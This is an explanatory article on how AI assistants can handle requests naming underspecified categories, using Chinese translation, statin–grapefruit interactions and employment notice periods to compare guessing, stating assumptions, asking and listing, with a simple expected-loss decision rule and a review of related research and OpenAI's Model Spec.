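# How AI assistants should handle requests that name an underspecified category

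## What is an underspecified category?

A category named in a request to an AI assistant is underspecified when the right answer depends on which member of the category the person means, and neither the request nor its context shows which one. A member is one of the distinct things the category covers. For example, Cantonese is a member of "Chinese", simvastatin of "statins", and German employment law of "employment law". A reading is one interpretation of the request, usually one that assumes a particular member.

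"Translate this into Chinese", "Can I drink grapefruit juice with statins?" and "How much notice must my employer give me?" all seem complete, but each has several correct answers. A person who acts on one that doesn't fit their case may send a letter the recipient can't read, give up a harmless drink or leave a job months too early.

### What the answers are

In speech, "Chinese" covers Mandarin, the standard language of mainland China and Taiwan, along with Cantonese, Hokkien, Shanghainese, Hakka and others. Someone who knows only Mandarin cannot follow a conversation in Cantonese. In writing, mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. Formal writing follows Mandarin wording nearly everywhere, including in Hong Kong, but Cantonese speakers also write as they speak, mostly in messages and other informal text. So "They are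 not at home" has at least three correct translations: 他们不在家 (Mandarin, simplified characters), 他們不在家 (Mandarin, traditional characters) and 佢哋唔喺屋企 (Cantonese). The two Mandarin versions differ by one character, and the Cantonese version shares no characters with either.

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. Doctors in the UK can prescribe five of them: atorvastatin, fluvastatin, pravastatin, rosuvastatin and simvastatin (NHS 111 Wales, *Cholesterol-lowering medicines, statins*). Lovastatin and pitavastatin are used elsewhere. The National Health Service (NHS) page *Simvastatin* tells patients taking the drug to avoid grapefruit juice, while the NHS page *Atorvastatin* allows one or two small glasses a day. The NHS pages *Pravastatin* and *Rosuvastatin* tell patients to eat as normal and do not mention grapefruit.

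That silence has a good reason. An enzyme in the small intestine, CYP3A4, breaks down many drugs before they reach the blood, and grapefruit juice blocks it. With certain statins, as the US Food and Drug Administration explains in the FDA's *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, a lot of juice can leave too much of the drug in the body and raise the risk of liver and muscle damage. But CYP3A4 matters much more for some drugs than for others. The physician Howard LeWine, in *Do I need to avoid grapefruit if I am on a statin?*, puts atorvastatin, lovastatin and simvastatin on the affected side and pitavastatin, pravastatin and rosuvastatin on the unaffected side. Harvard Health Publishing's *Correction* adds fluvastatin to the unaffected drugs. (Its editors were fixing an error in their own table of which statins interact, so the mistake is an easy one to make.)

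Even a single member of a category can leave some room for interpretation. When a reader's atorvastatin came with an instruction to avoid grapefruit entirely, LeWine replied that an occasional small amount with a low dose was probably fine.

Notice periods vary even more. In Great Britain, section 86 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* entitles anyone with at least a month's service to one week's notice, rising after two years to one week for each year worked, up to twelve weeks. Notice under Germany's Civil Code starts at four weeks and reaches four months after ten years, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. The German maximum is seven months, which was the statutory period for a woman with almost 30 years' service in a Federal Labour Court case that the law firm Heuking (2015) described. In the United States, the main federal wage law, the Fair Labor Standards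 Act, requires no notice of dismissal. The US Department of Labor's *Wages, Pay and Benefits* adds that another federal law, the WARN Act, provides for notice before some layoffs and that some states may have their own rules.

| Length of service | Great Britain | Germany | US Fair Labor Standards Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 week | 4 weeks | none |
| 5 years | 5 weeks | 2 months | none |
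| 10 years | 10 weeks | 4 months | none |
| 30 years | 12 weeks | 7 months | none |

These are minimums, and the UK government's page *Redundancy* states that a British contract can give more than the statutory period but not less. So a person asking about notice has left out at least the country, the length of service and the terms of the contract. Of these, only the country is a choice between members of a category. An assistant needs to know the country to choose the right scale, but it can then set out the whole scale and let the person find the right row.

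### General words, ambiguous words and vague words

In everyday English, people call all of this "ambiguity". Linguists and philosophers of language use the word more narrowly, and their distinctions help show what information an assistant is missing.

"Bank" is lexically ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings. "Cousin" has one meaning, which leaves the cousin's sex open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) calls such words sense-general and gives the example of "aunt", which is true of both a mother's sister and a father's sister. "Tall" is vague because some people are clearly tall and some clearly are not, with no sharp line between them. A person who asks whether someone is tall may need to add "for a jockey", but has no list of members to pick from. "Statins", by contrast, names a category whose members a pharmacist can list.

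The terminology is inconsistent. Some linguists use "vague" for what the encyclopedia calls "sense-general", and "unspecified", "neutral" and "indefinite" are other terms for the same thing.

The notice question doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because it contains no category noun. The underspecified word is "must". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most semanticists now think that context determines which rules a word like "must" refers to, much as it determines whom "I" refers to. An assistant faces the same difficulty here as with statins, because "must" could refer to several bodies of employment law, and the answer differs between them.

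How can one tell a general word from an ambiguous one? Noticing that a sentence can describe two different situations is not enough, since nearly every sentence can. The linguists Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), collected the tests then in use, and the most useful of them here is the identity test. It works like this:

1. Take two sentences that both contain the suspect word.
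2. Join them so that the word appears only once, for instance with "and so did". English allows this shortening only if the word has the same meaning in both halves.
3. Try to understand the result in a crossed way, with one sense in the first half and the other in the second.

A word is general if the crossed understanding is available, and ambiguous if that understanding is missing or works only as a joke. In one of Zwicky and Sadock's examples, Morton and Oliver "tossed down their lunches", which means either that both men bolted their food or that both threw it to the ground. Nobody takes it to mean that Morton ate his lunch and Oliver threw his, so "tossed down" is ambiguous.

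If Ana takes simvastatin and Ben takes pravastatin, we can naturally say "Ana takes a statin, and so does Ben." The word "statin" clearly has one meaning, which covers both drugs.

"Chinese" is harder to classify. It is ambiguous between a language and a cuisine, which is why "Ana speaks Chinese, and Ben ordered it" sounds silly, but the verb "translate" rules out the cuisine. Among the languages, "Mei speaks Chinese, and so does Ka-ming" seems fine when Mei speaks Mandarin and Ka-ming speaks Cantonese, which suggests that the word is general. But many people also use "Chinese" to mean only Mandarin, one of the languages the broad sense covers, and this complicates the classification.

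Zwicky and Sadock showed that the identity test cannot decide cases of this kind. Their example is "dog", which can mean any canine or only a male one. If "dog" has two senses, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" should not allow one sense for me and the other for Harold. But if I saw a male dog and Harold saw a dog of either sex, we both saw a canine, so the sentence is true in the broad sense. It therefore sounds fine whether the word has one meaning or two. Similarly, Mei and Ka-ming both speak Chinese in the broad sense, whatever the narrow sense may be.

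A different test from the same paper works a little better. If a word has a narrow sense inside a broad one, a speaker should be able to deny the narrow sense without contradiction. A breeder can say that a bitch isn't a dog, but nobody can sensibly say that a lioness isn't a lion. By this test, "That isn't a statin, it's simvastatin" is nonsense. But people do say "That isn't Chinese, it's Cantonese," and others correct them. Probably only some English speakers have a narrow sense of "Chinese" that means Mandarin. An assistant cannot tell from the word alone whether a user is one of them, and even a user who means Mandarin has not specified a script.

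Someone who uses an ambiguous word like "bank" nearly always has one of its meanings in mind and could say which, but someone who uses a general word like "statins" may have no particular drug in mind, or may take one without knowing that the drugs differ in any way that matters. A question about statins can also have a good general answer, whereas no general answer about banks covers both rivers and finance.

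### When a category needs resolving

Almost every noun is general in some respect, so an assistant can't practically narrow down each one before answering. A workable criterion is that a category needs narrowing down only if its members call for different answers to the user's question.

The question "What are statins?" is about the category itself, so an assistant has no reason to ask which statin the user means. Patient guidance from Ireland's Health Service Executive answers the question in full by defining statins as a group of medicines that lower the level of cholesterol in the blood.

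Whether a category is underspecified depends on the question. "Can I take statins while I'm pregnant?" names the category as loosely as the grapefruit question does, but the NHS gives the same advice for simvastatin, atorvastatin, pravastatin and rosuvastatin. It does not recommend any of them in pregnancy, and it tells women to stop taking them three months before they start trying to conceive. An assistant can therefore answer without knowing which of the four the user means. For breastfeeding, the answer depends on the drug. Doctors do not usually prescribe simvastatin to women who are breastfeeding, but these women can usually take pravastatin or rosuvastatin after checking with a pharmacist or doctor.

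The same is true of the other requests. Northern Ireland has its own employment law, but the notice periods in *Giving or getting notice from your job*, on the Northern Irish government's website nidirect, match the British ones, so "I work in the UK" is enough to find the statutory minimum. In translation, "He is not at home" is 他不在家 in both simplified and traditional characters, so the script does not matter for that sentence, though Cantonese would still need different words.

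Context sometimes settles which member of the category is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an order of filet mignon, which leaves open whether the meat should be cooked, though a restaurant customer expects it cooked and a butcher's customer expects it raw. Similarly, the title of LeWine's column on grapefruit refers only to "a statin", but the reader's letter begins by saying that a doctor has just prescribed atorvastatin, so an assistant answering it would have no need to ask which statin the reader takes. In other cases, context only makes one member likelier. British spelling in a question about notice, for example, makes Great Britain likelier but doesn't rule out Ireland or Australia.

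The criterion does not specify how different the answers must be. "Avoid it" and "no more than one or two small glasses a day" are different answers, but they may be much the same advice for someone who was wondering about a pint every morning. How large a difference must be to be worth resolving depends on what is at stake for the user. Applying the criterion also requires knowing that the members of the category differ, so a model that does not know that statins differ will see no need to resolve the category.

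### The possible responses

An assistant that meets an underspecified category can respond in five ways. The examples all answer the grapefruit question.

| Response | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent choice | Answers for one member and does not say that it made a choice | "No, you should avoid it." |
| Stated assumption | Answers for one member and says which one it assumes | "Assuming you take simvastatin, you should avoid it." |
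| Clarifying question | Asks, before answering, which member the user means | "Which statin do you take?" |
| Covering answer | Gives the answer for each relevant member, with labels, in one reply | "Simvastatin or lovastatin: avoid it. Atorvastatin: one or two small glasses a day at most. Any other statin: no restriction." |
| General answer | Says something about the category as a whole | "Some statins interact with grapefruit juice and some don't. Check the leaflet for yours." |

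A clarifying question, unlike similar responses, comes before the answer. An assistant that answers for simvastatin and then adds "Do you take a different one?" has stated an assumption and followed it up, so the user already has an answer they can use.

A covering answer can put members with the same answer on one line, so the seven statins above need only three lines. A clarifying question can use the same groups, so a user who takes pravastatin or rosuvastatin does not have to say which.

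A general answer can say that members of a category differ, or it can give one rule for all of them. Health bodies publish both kinds. The FDA correctly tells patients that grapefruit juice affects some statins and that they should find out whether it affects theirs. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Statins cholesterol lowering medicines* instead tells everyone on statins to avoid the juice. That rule is safe for every statin but stricter than necessary for several, so a patient on pravastatin gives up grapefruit juice unnecessarily. The HSE's *Taking statins with other medicines* combines the two approaches by telling all patients to avoid the juice, then adding that some statins can interact with it.

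Not every request allows a general answer. The question about notice does: "It depends on your country, your contract and how long you have worked there" is true, though it gives little information. But a translation has to be in a particular language and script, so an assistant that produces one has chosen a member of the category, whether or not it says so.

A model's default member is the one it assumes when the request doesn't specify a member. In a silent choice, the default alone determines which member the answer covers, and the user cannot see which one was assumed. "No, you should avoid it" reads the same whether the assistant had information that the user took simvastatin, applied a blanket rule to all statins, or did not account for there being more than one.

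## When is it best to pick, to ask or to answer for all?

People deal with underspecified requests all the time, usually without much trouble. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from 8 language families and found the same system in all of them: a listener signals that a message was unclear, and the speaker repairs it. People use this system often, but they don't ask about every ambiguous word. Whether they ask depends on how much a misunderstanding would matter and how much work it would take to prevent one. An assistant can weigh the same two factors, and with some simplifying assumptions, they give a rule that can be worked through by hand.

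### Grounding and joint effort

"Grounding" is psychologists' term for the process by which two people come to share the belief that the listener has understood the speaker. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains that people aim to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", rather than perfectly. That criterion is higher for a telephone number than for gossip, because the caller needs every digit. In one set of British calls to directory enquiries, customers read the number back more than 70% of the time.

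Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that people in a conversation try to minimise the total work they do between them, an idea now known as the principle of least collaborative effort. It often takes less work overall for a speaker to say something rough and let the listener ask about it than to phrase everything properly the first time, as older theories had expected speakers to do. On this view, a person who types "statins" may reasonably expect the assistant to ask for the name of the drug if it matters, and isn't necessarily being careless.

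The easiest way to reach understanding depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven burdens of communicating, including composing a message, reading it, waiting for a reply, changing speakers and repairing a mistake. Changing speakers is easy face to face, so a quick question takes little effort. It is much harder by letter or email, so people try to get more done in each message.

Chatting with an AI assistant combines the speed of conversation with the permanence of writing. Replies come within seconds, so a question causes little delay, and the text stays on the screen, where the user can skim it. The assistant can also write a long answer with almost no effort, whereas a bartender has to recite all eight drinks, so nearly all the burden of a long chatbot answer falls on the reader. This suggests that an assistant should list the possibilities somewhat more readily than a person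 would.

### What people do when they are unsure

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between guessing, listing and asking. In their first experiment, 125 native English speakers from the US and UK imagined scenes such as a customer walking into a bar that serves cocktails and soft drinks and asking, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or they could ask what the customer wanted. The partial lists came with a condition, along the lines of "if you want a soft drink", so they were closer to stated assumptions than to silent choices.

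The experiment had a 2×2 design in which the bar had either four drinks or eight, and customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. Each participant saw all four combinations.

Participants who were unsure what the customer wanted tended to list all the drinks when there were four and ask a question when there were eight. With four drinks, being unsure raised the odds of a full list about sevenfold but made no clear difference to the number of questions. With eight, it raised the odds of a question about fivefold. When the list was long but the customer's taste was fairly clear, participants more often named only the drinks that fitted.

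Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this pattern with expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. A reply's expected regret is the average of how much better the ideal reply would have been for each thing the customer might want, weighted by how likely each is. Decision theorists also call the expected regret of the best available reply the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most that learning the customer's wish could be worth.

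In the researchers' model, a partial list is worth 1 if it suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't. A full list always suits the customer but takes effort, so it is worth 1 minus a penalty. When the researchers fitted the model to the participants' choices, the penalty was 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. The estimated chance that the customer wanted the less likely kind of drink was 0.17 when the scene pointed to one kind and 0.49 when it didn't.

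Suppose the bar has eight drinks and the customer could want either kind. A partial list then has an expected regret of 0.49 and a full list 0.32, so the full list is better, but it is still an expensive reply. With four drinks, its expected regret is only 0.11. The model makes a question more likely as the expected regret of the best reply rises, and the chance of a question passes one half when that regret reaches 0.18. Putting the average fitted values into the formula gives roughly these figures:

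| Situation | Best reply without asking | Its expected regret | Chance of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drinks, taste fairly clear | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| 4 drinks, taste unclear | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| 8 drinks, taste fairly clear | Partial list | 0.17 | 49% |
| 8 drinks, taste unclear | Full list | 0.32 | 62% |

This model fitted participants' choices better than versions that ignored the effort of listing or the uncertainty about the customer. It did not account for the tendency of participants who guessed to pick whichever kind of drink the scene had mentioned last.

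The second experiment, on instructions, recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm, but mistakes in other scenes were more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

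A little uncertainty (two cabinets instead of one) raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points. More uncertainty (three cabinets) did not raise it further, but it made people less willing to act without asking. When mistakes would be more serious, the rating rose by only 4 or 5 points.

That last effect is surprisingly small, perhaps because asking a friend which cabinet to open is so easy that people do it whatever the stakes. The experiments show what people find natural, which isn't necessarily the best policy for an assistant whose mistakes range from an awkward translation to a drug interaction.

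### A decision rule

To compare the possible responses, we can give the right answer a value of 1 and measure everything else on the same scale. The rule needs seven numbers:

- *n* is the number of members in the category.
- *p* is the probability that the user means the likeliest member.
- *L* is the harm done by a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice, on top of the lost value of the right answer.
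- *s* is the chance that the user notices when a stated assumption is wrong.
- *c* is the cost to the user of dealing with a question.
- *q* is the chance that the user cannot or will not answer the question.
- *d* is the cost of reading the answer for each extra member.

An assistant that silently picks the most likely member is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. When it is wrong, the user loses the value of the right answer and suffers the harm, for a total loss of 1 + *L*.

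If the assistant states its assumption, it is wrong just as often, but the user has a chance *s* of noticing the mistake. A user who notices can correct the assistant, which takes about as much effort as answering a question, so the loss is only *c*. A user who doesn't notice still loses 1 + *L*.

Every user loses *c* when the assistant asks a clarifying question. With probability *q*, the assistant gets no usable reply, so the user gets no answer and loses another 1. A covering answer gives everyone what they need, but each user has to read past *n* − 1 entries that don't apply to them.

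| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Silent choice | (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) |
| Stated assumption | (1 − *p*)[*sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *L*)] |
| Clarifying question | *q* + *c* |
| Covering answer | *d*(*n* − 1) |

The best response is the one with the smallest expected loss.

Whatever values we put into the formulas, a stated assumption beats a silent choice as long as some users notice mistakes and correcting one is less trouble than living with it. The gain is (1 − *p*)*s*(1 + *L* − *c*). The formulas leave out the time it takes to read "assuming you take simvastatin", so a silent choice can still be right, but only when the assistant is practically certain, because the phrase is so quick to read.

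The choice between asking and listing doesn't depend on *p* or *L*, because both lead to the right answer. Listing is better when *n* − 1 is less than (*q* + *c*)/*d*, that is, when the irrelevant entries together are less of a burden than a question.

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) offers some evidence of how many irrelevant entries are as much trouble to a user as one question. It introduces a set of ambiguous questions about photographs. In its scheme, a model should answer directly if one object stands out, list the possibilities if there are two or three, and ask if there are five or more. Three people then chose a strategy for each of 200 examples. The majority agreed with the scheme in 48 of 50 cases where the context made the object obvious, but in only 32 of 50 cases meant for listing and 32 of 50 meant for asking. Many of the disputes were about pictures with three or four candidates.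 If asking becomes better than listing somewhere between three and five candidates, a question is about as much trouble as two to four irrelevant entries.

The bar experiment gives a similar figure. The full list contained two unwanted drinks in the small bar and four in the large one, so the penalty for each was about 0.055 or 0.08. At those rates, the 0.18 at which a question becomes as likely as not equals the penalty for two or three unwanted drinks. Tsvilodub and colleagues say 0.18 could represent the penalty for asking, but they didn't vary that penalty, so the comparison is rough. An unwanted entry on a screen should also carry a smaller penalty than a drink read aloud, since the reader can skip to the right label.

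### Three worked examples

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. The lowest loss in each column is in bold.

| | "Translate this into Chinese" | "Can I drink grapefruit juice with statins?" | "How much notice must my employer give me?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability of the likeliest member | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *L*, harm of an unnoticed error | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| *s*, chance of noticing an error | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
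| *c*, cost of a question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *q*, chance of no usable reply | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| *d*, cost of each extra entry | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *n*, number of members | 2 | 5 | 190 |
| Loss from a silent choice | 0.15 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| Loss from a stated assumption | **0.024** | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Loss from a clarifying question | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.15** |
| Loss from a covering answer | 0.10 | **0.12** | 5.67 |

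#### Chinese

The translation is a formal letter, so the two members of the category are standard written Chinese in simplified characters and in traditional characters. Each extra entry adds a large loss because it is a whole second translation. With these numbers, the assistant should translate into simplified characters and say so. The expected loss is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 0.024, about a quarter of the loss from giving both versions.

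Giving both versions becomes better if *p* drops below 0.58, *L* rises above 8.1 or *s* drops below 0.36. A low *s* is probably the most common case. A user who can't read Chinese won't see that the script is wrong, and the phrase "simplified characters" may mean nothing to them. They would be more likely to catch the mistake if the assistant said "in the characters used in mainland China", because they probably know their customer lives in Taipei.

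The length of the text matters too. For a single sentence, *d* could easily be under 0.024, in which case the assistant should give both.

#### Statins

The five members are the statins UK doctors can prescribe. A wrong guess could do real harm, and quite a few people couldn't name their statin on the spot. Listing all five has a penalty of 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, compared with 0.30 for asking.

Asking becomes better if *q* falls below 0.02, if there are more than 11 statins to list, or if each extra entry adds more than 0.075 to the loss. The last condition is borderline, since the larger bar gave a figure of about 0.08 per unwanted drink. With that figure, listing five statins separately would produce a loss of 0.32, and the assistant should ask. But three of the five have the same answer and can share a line, so the assistant needs only three lines. This reduces the loss to 0.16 with the higher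 figure and 0.06 with the original one.

A stated assumption would need a *p* above 0.94, which it might have if the user had mentioned simvastatin earlier in the conversation. Reducing the harm wouldn't be enough. Even with *L* at zero, a stated assumption loses 0.22 because it so often gives an answer about the wrong drug.

#### Notice periods

The category has about 190 members if each country counts as one. Nobody wants to read 190 entries, but almost everyone knows which country they work in, so a question takes little effort and nearly always gets an answer. Asking loses 0.15, a fifth as much as giving the best guess with a stated assumption.

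Stating an assumption becomes better if *p* rises above 0.86, but British spelling alone wouldn't justify that much confidence. Answering for every possible country becomes better if there are five or fewer. For example, if the user has said their job is in Britain or Germany, the penalty for giving both answers is just 0.03.

The value of a question depends on what else the assistant could do. A question about statins would be well worth asking if the assistant could otherwise only guess silently, because the answer would save the user an expected loss of 3.60. But if the assistant can give a list with an expected loss of only 0.12, the answer can save at most 0.12. Research that compares asking only with guessing will therefore overstate the value of questions.

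### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers were studying the choice between acting and asking long before chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment without asking.

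An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Horvitz plotted the expected utilities of doing nothing, asking and acting against the probability that the user wanted the service, and got three straight lines. Their crossing points give two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is absorbed in other work, so the program should be more certain that the user wants one before opening it.

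Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. The equivalent for an assistant is a general answer, such as telling the user to check the leaflet for their statin. To include general answers in the rule, we would need to know how much of the full answer's value they provide. The statin answer would have to provide at least 88% of it to match the list of five.

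*Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) describes the Bayesian Receptionist, a program that combined grounding with expected utility to handle front-desk requests at Microsoft, such as calling a shuttle. The program counted the questions it had asked and could adjust the penalty for asking based on that count. The rule above has no such adjustment, but we could easily add one by letting *c* grow with each question.

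Once an assistant has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank questions using about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each paired with a clarifying question and its answer. They scored a question by taking each possible answer, multiplying its probability by how useful it would be, and adding up the results:

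value of a question = Σ P(answer) × U(post with that answer added)

In their example, someone needs help with Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the person can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking whether they run a specific version on a specific type of processor is worse, because the reply will probably be "no" or "I do not know", and neither helps much.

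This formula ranks questions but can't show whether any is worth asking, because it leaves out the burden of asking and the value of answering straight away. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes both. Its method has a language model estimate how likely each possible intention is, simulate the user's answers to a question, and calculate how much better its final choice would be on average. The model asks the question if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

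Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and both needed a different setting for each task.

In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, the method did well only when the penalty for each question was small. With a penalty of 0.05, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. A model with accurate probabilities would ask only when the expected gain was greater than the penalty, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that never asks. Unless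 this result was bad luck, the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

### Uncertain probabilities

*CATWAY* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions, proves that asking is best exactly when the answer would reduce the decision's expected loss by more than the loss from asking. But the proof assumes that the robot's probabilities are the true ones, which real assistants can't count on. Dong and colleagues found that the models gave reasonably accurate probabilities when guessing animals and less accurate ones in medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters more.

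The rule often doesn't need an exact probability. In the examples above, a stated assumption is best for the Chinese letter at any *p* above 0.58, a list is best for statins at any *p* below 0.94, and a question is best for notice periods at any *p* below 0.86. An assistant that knows only that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.7 can still handle statins and notice periods correctly. If the range includes a threshold, as it does for the Chinese letter, the assistant also needs a policy for choosing when *p* is uncertain, such as picking the response whose worst case is least bad. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) covers this situation, where the value of information depends on the policy as well as on the probabilities.

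Being too confident is much worse than being too cautious, which wastes only a little of the user's time. Suppose an assistant believes that 95% of people who ask about statins take simvastatin, but the true figure is 40%. It calculates a loss of 0.09 if it assumes simvastatin and says so, and 0.12 if it gives a list, so it makes the assumption. The real loss is 1.12, more than nine times the loss from a list.

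The chance that users notice a wrong assumption, *s*, is just as uncertain and gets less attention. Designers of telephone voice systems have known about this problem for years, because those systems often confirm things in passing ("When do you want to travel to Boston?"). Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts report in *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that users become confused about how to respond when a system wrongly presents something as correct. Nuance's design guide *Requesting confirmation* adds that users may miss the error or feel reluctant to correct it, and recommends confirming in passing only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. This largely matches the rule, since a stated assumption does best when *p* is high and *L* is low.

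Chatbot users can reread the answer, which should help. But if they stop reading at "avoid it", they will miss a note about simvastatin at the end, so the assistant should state its assumption first.

### Users who don't know which member applies

A question is useless if the user can't answer it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither what the assistant believes nor what it may or should do next. "I don't know" is usually such an answer.

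In the rule, *q* combines people who don't know the answer with people who don't bother to reply. The difference matters for statins because an assistant can still give the full list to someone who says "I don't know". If all of the 20% without a usable reply said this, asking first would lose 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.124, almost exactly as much as giving the list straight away. If they all left without replying, asking would lose 0.30. Leaving without replying may be common in written conversations. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, people on the forum often start to clear up a misunderstanding and then don't finish.

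The rule also makes covering answers look slightly better than they are, because it assumes that everyone can find the right line. A person who doesn't know which statin they take can't use the list yet, though they learn that they need to check the box. A person who is sure they take pravastatin but actually takes simvastatin will get the wrong advice whether the assistant asks or lists. If 5% of users make this mistake, it adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 to the loss from each option. The list is still better, but its loss rises from 0.12 to 0.42, so the assistant would do well to suggest checking the name on the packet.

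The assistant can often find a different question that the user can answer. Many people couldn't say which characters a business contact reads, but they know where the contact lives. Similarly, "Which country do you work in?" is easier to answer than "Which country's law governs your contract?", though a lawyer might prefer the second question for someone who works remotely for a foreign company.

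### More than one missing fact

The rule treats each request as lacking only one fact, but the question about notice periods lacks several. With the numbers above, asking for the length of service as well as the country would add another penalty of 0.15, while giving a four-line scale of notice periods by length of service would add 0.09. So once the assistant knows the country, it should give the whole scale.

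Planning a whole sequence of questions is harder. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that calculating the value of perfect information in decisions with several steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Dong and colleagues have their models look only one question ahead. This is probably good enough for most everyday requests, since few need more than one or two questions. It can fail when two questions are useful only together, because neither looks worth asking by itself.

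### Comparing harm with inconvenience

The rule puts muscle damage and reading time on one scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that such things have no obvious common unit, since an overly long answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. Some scale is unavoidable, though, because any assistant that answers without asking has decided that the risk is worth the time saved.

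In the statin example, an unnoticed wrong answer has a penalty of 1 + *L* = 6 and an extra line has a penalty of 0.03, so preventing one such answer is worth 200 extra lines of reading. If that seems too low, *L* can be raised, and the assistant should still give the list. If a decision depends heavily on exactly how harm is weighed against time, it is safer to choose the response that avoids the harm.

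Clarifying questions take time and, as Dong and colleagues note, may also require sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. A list of statins lets people find their own drug without telling the assistant which one they take, but the rule doesn't count this benefit.

### Harm to other people

The person who makes a request isn't always the one who suffers from a wrong answer. Someone who asks about grapefruit juice may be shopping for an elderly parent. The shopper is less likely to know the drug's name, so *q* goes up, and less likely to notice that the assistant has assumed the wrong drug, so *s* goes down. Both changes make a list more attractive.

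Translation raises the problem even more often, because the person asking usually isn't the reader. For example, a factory manager who knows no Chinese might want to translate a safety notice for the staff. The other numbers are the same as for the letter, but *L* is 10, because a worker who misreads the notice could get hurt, and *s* is 0.3, because the manager can't check the script. Stating an assumption loses 0.77, compared with 0.10 for giving both versions.

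This works only if *L* includes harm to the workers. Dong and colleagues measure success by how well the result matches what the user wants, so an assistant that follows their method as it stands would consider the workers' safety only if the manager's aims included it. The manager might well be satisfied with a single quick translation, since the manager won't have to read it next to a machine.

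## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

OpenAI publishes rules for handling unclear requests in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It has revised the rules several times since 2024, and they call for weighing much the same downsides as the decision rule above. Researchers who test models find that they do less of this weighing than the rules call for. Most models simply answer an ambiguous question, though many will ask for clarification if the prompt offers that choice.

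### OpenAI's rules

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, OpenAI had changed it to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the new rule as a guideline, the easiest kind of rule to override. Developers and users can override a guideline without mentioning it, for instance by asking only for code.

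By October 2025, the heading also told the assistant to "consider uncertainty". In that version, OpenAI (2025) describes roughly this procedure:

1. Try to fill the gap from context or from trusted sources, such as the user's files or the web.
2. If the request is still unclear, attempt it anyway and tell the user what information would improve the answer.
3. Ask first if a wrong assumption would be too costly, or if the task is too ambiguous to attempt.

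When possible, the assistant should ask its question and start work at the same time. OpenAI also warns that trivial questions waste people's time, and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct.

So the assistant should normally answer and state its assumption, and ask a question first only as an exception. Another rule in the same version supports this approach: the assistant should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. That assumption works well for most people who ask for a Chinese translation, but less well for someone writing to a customer in Taipei.

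The worked examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| Request | What the assistant should do | What counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester | Asking which Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, or answer for San Francisco if it remembers that the user is a fan | Answering for San Francisco without that context |
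| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Writing a generic card |
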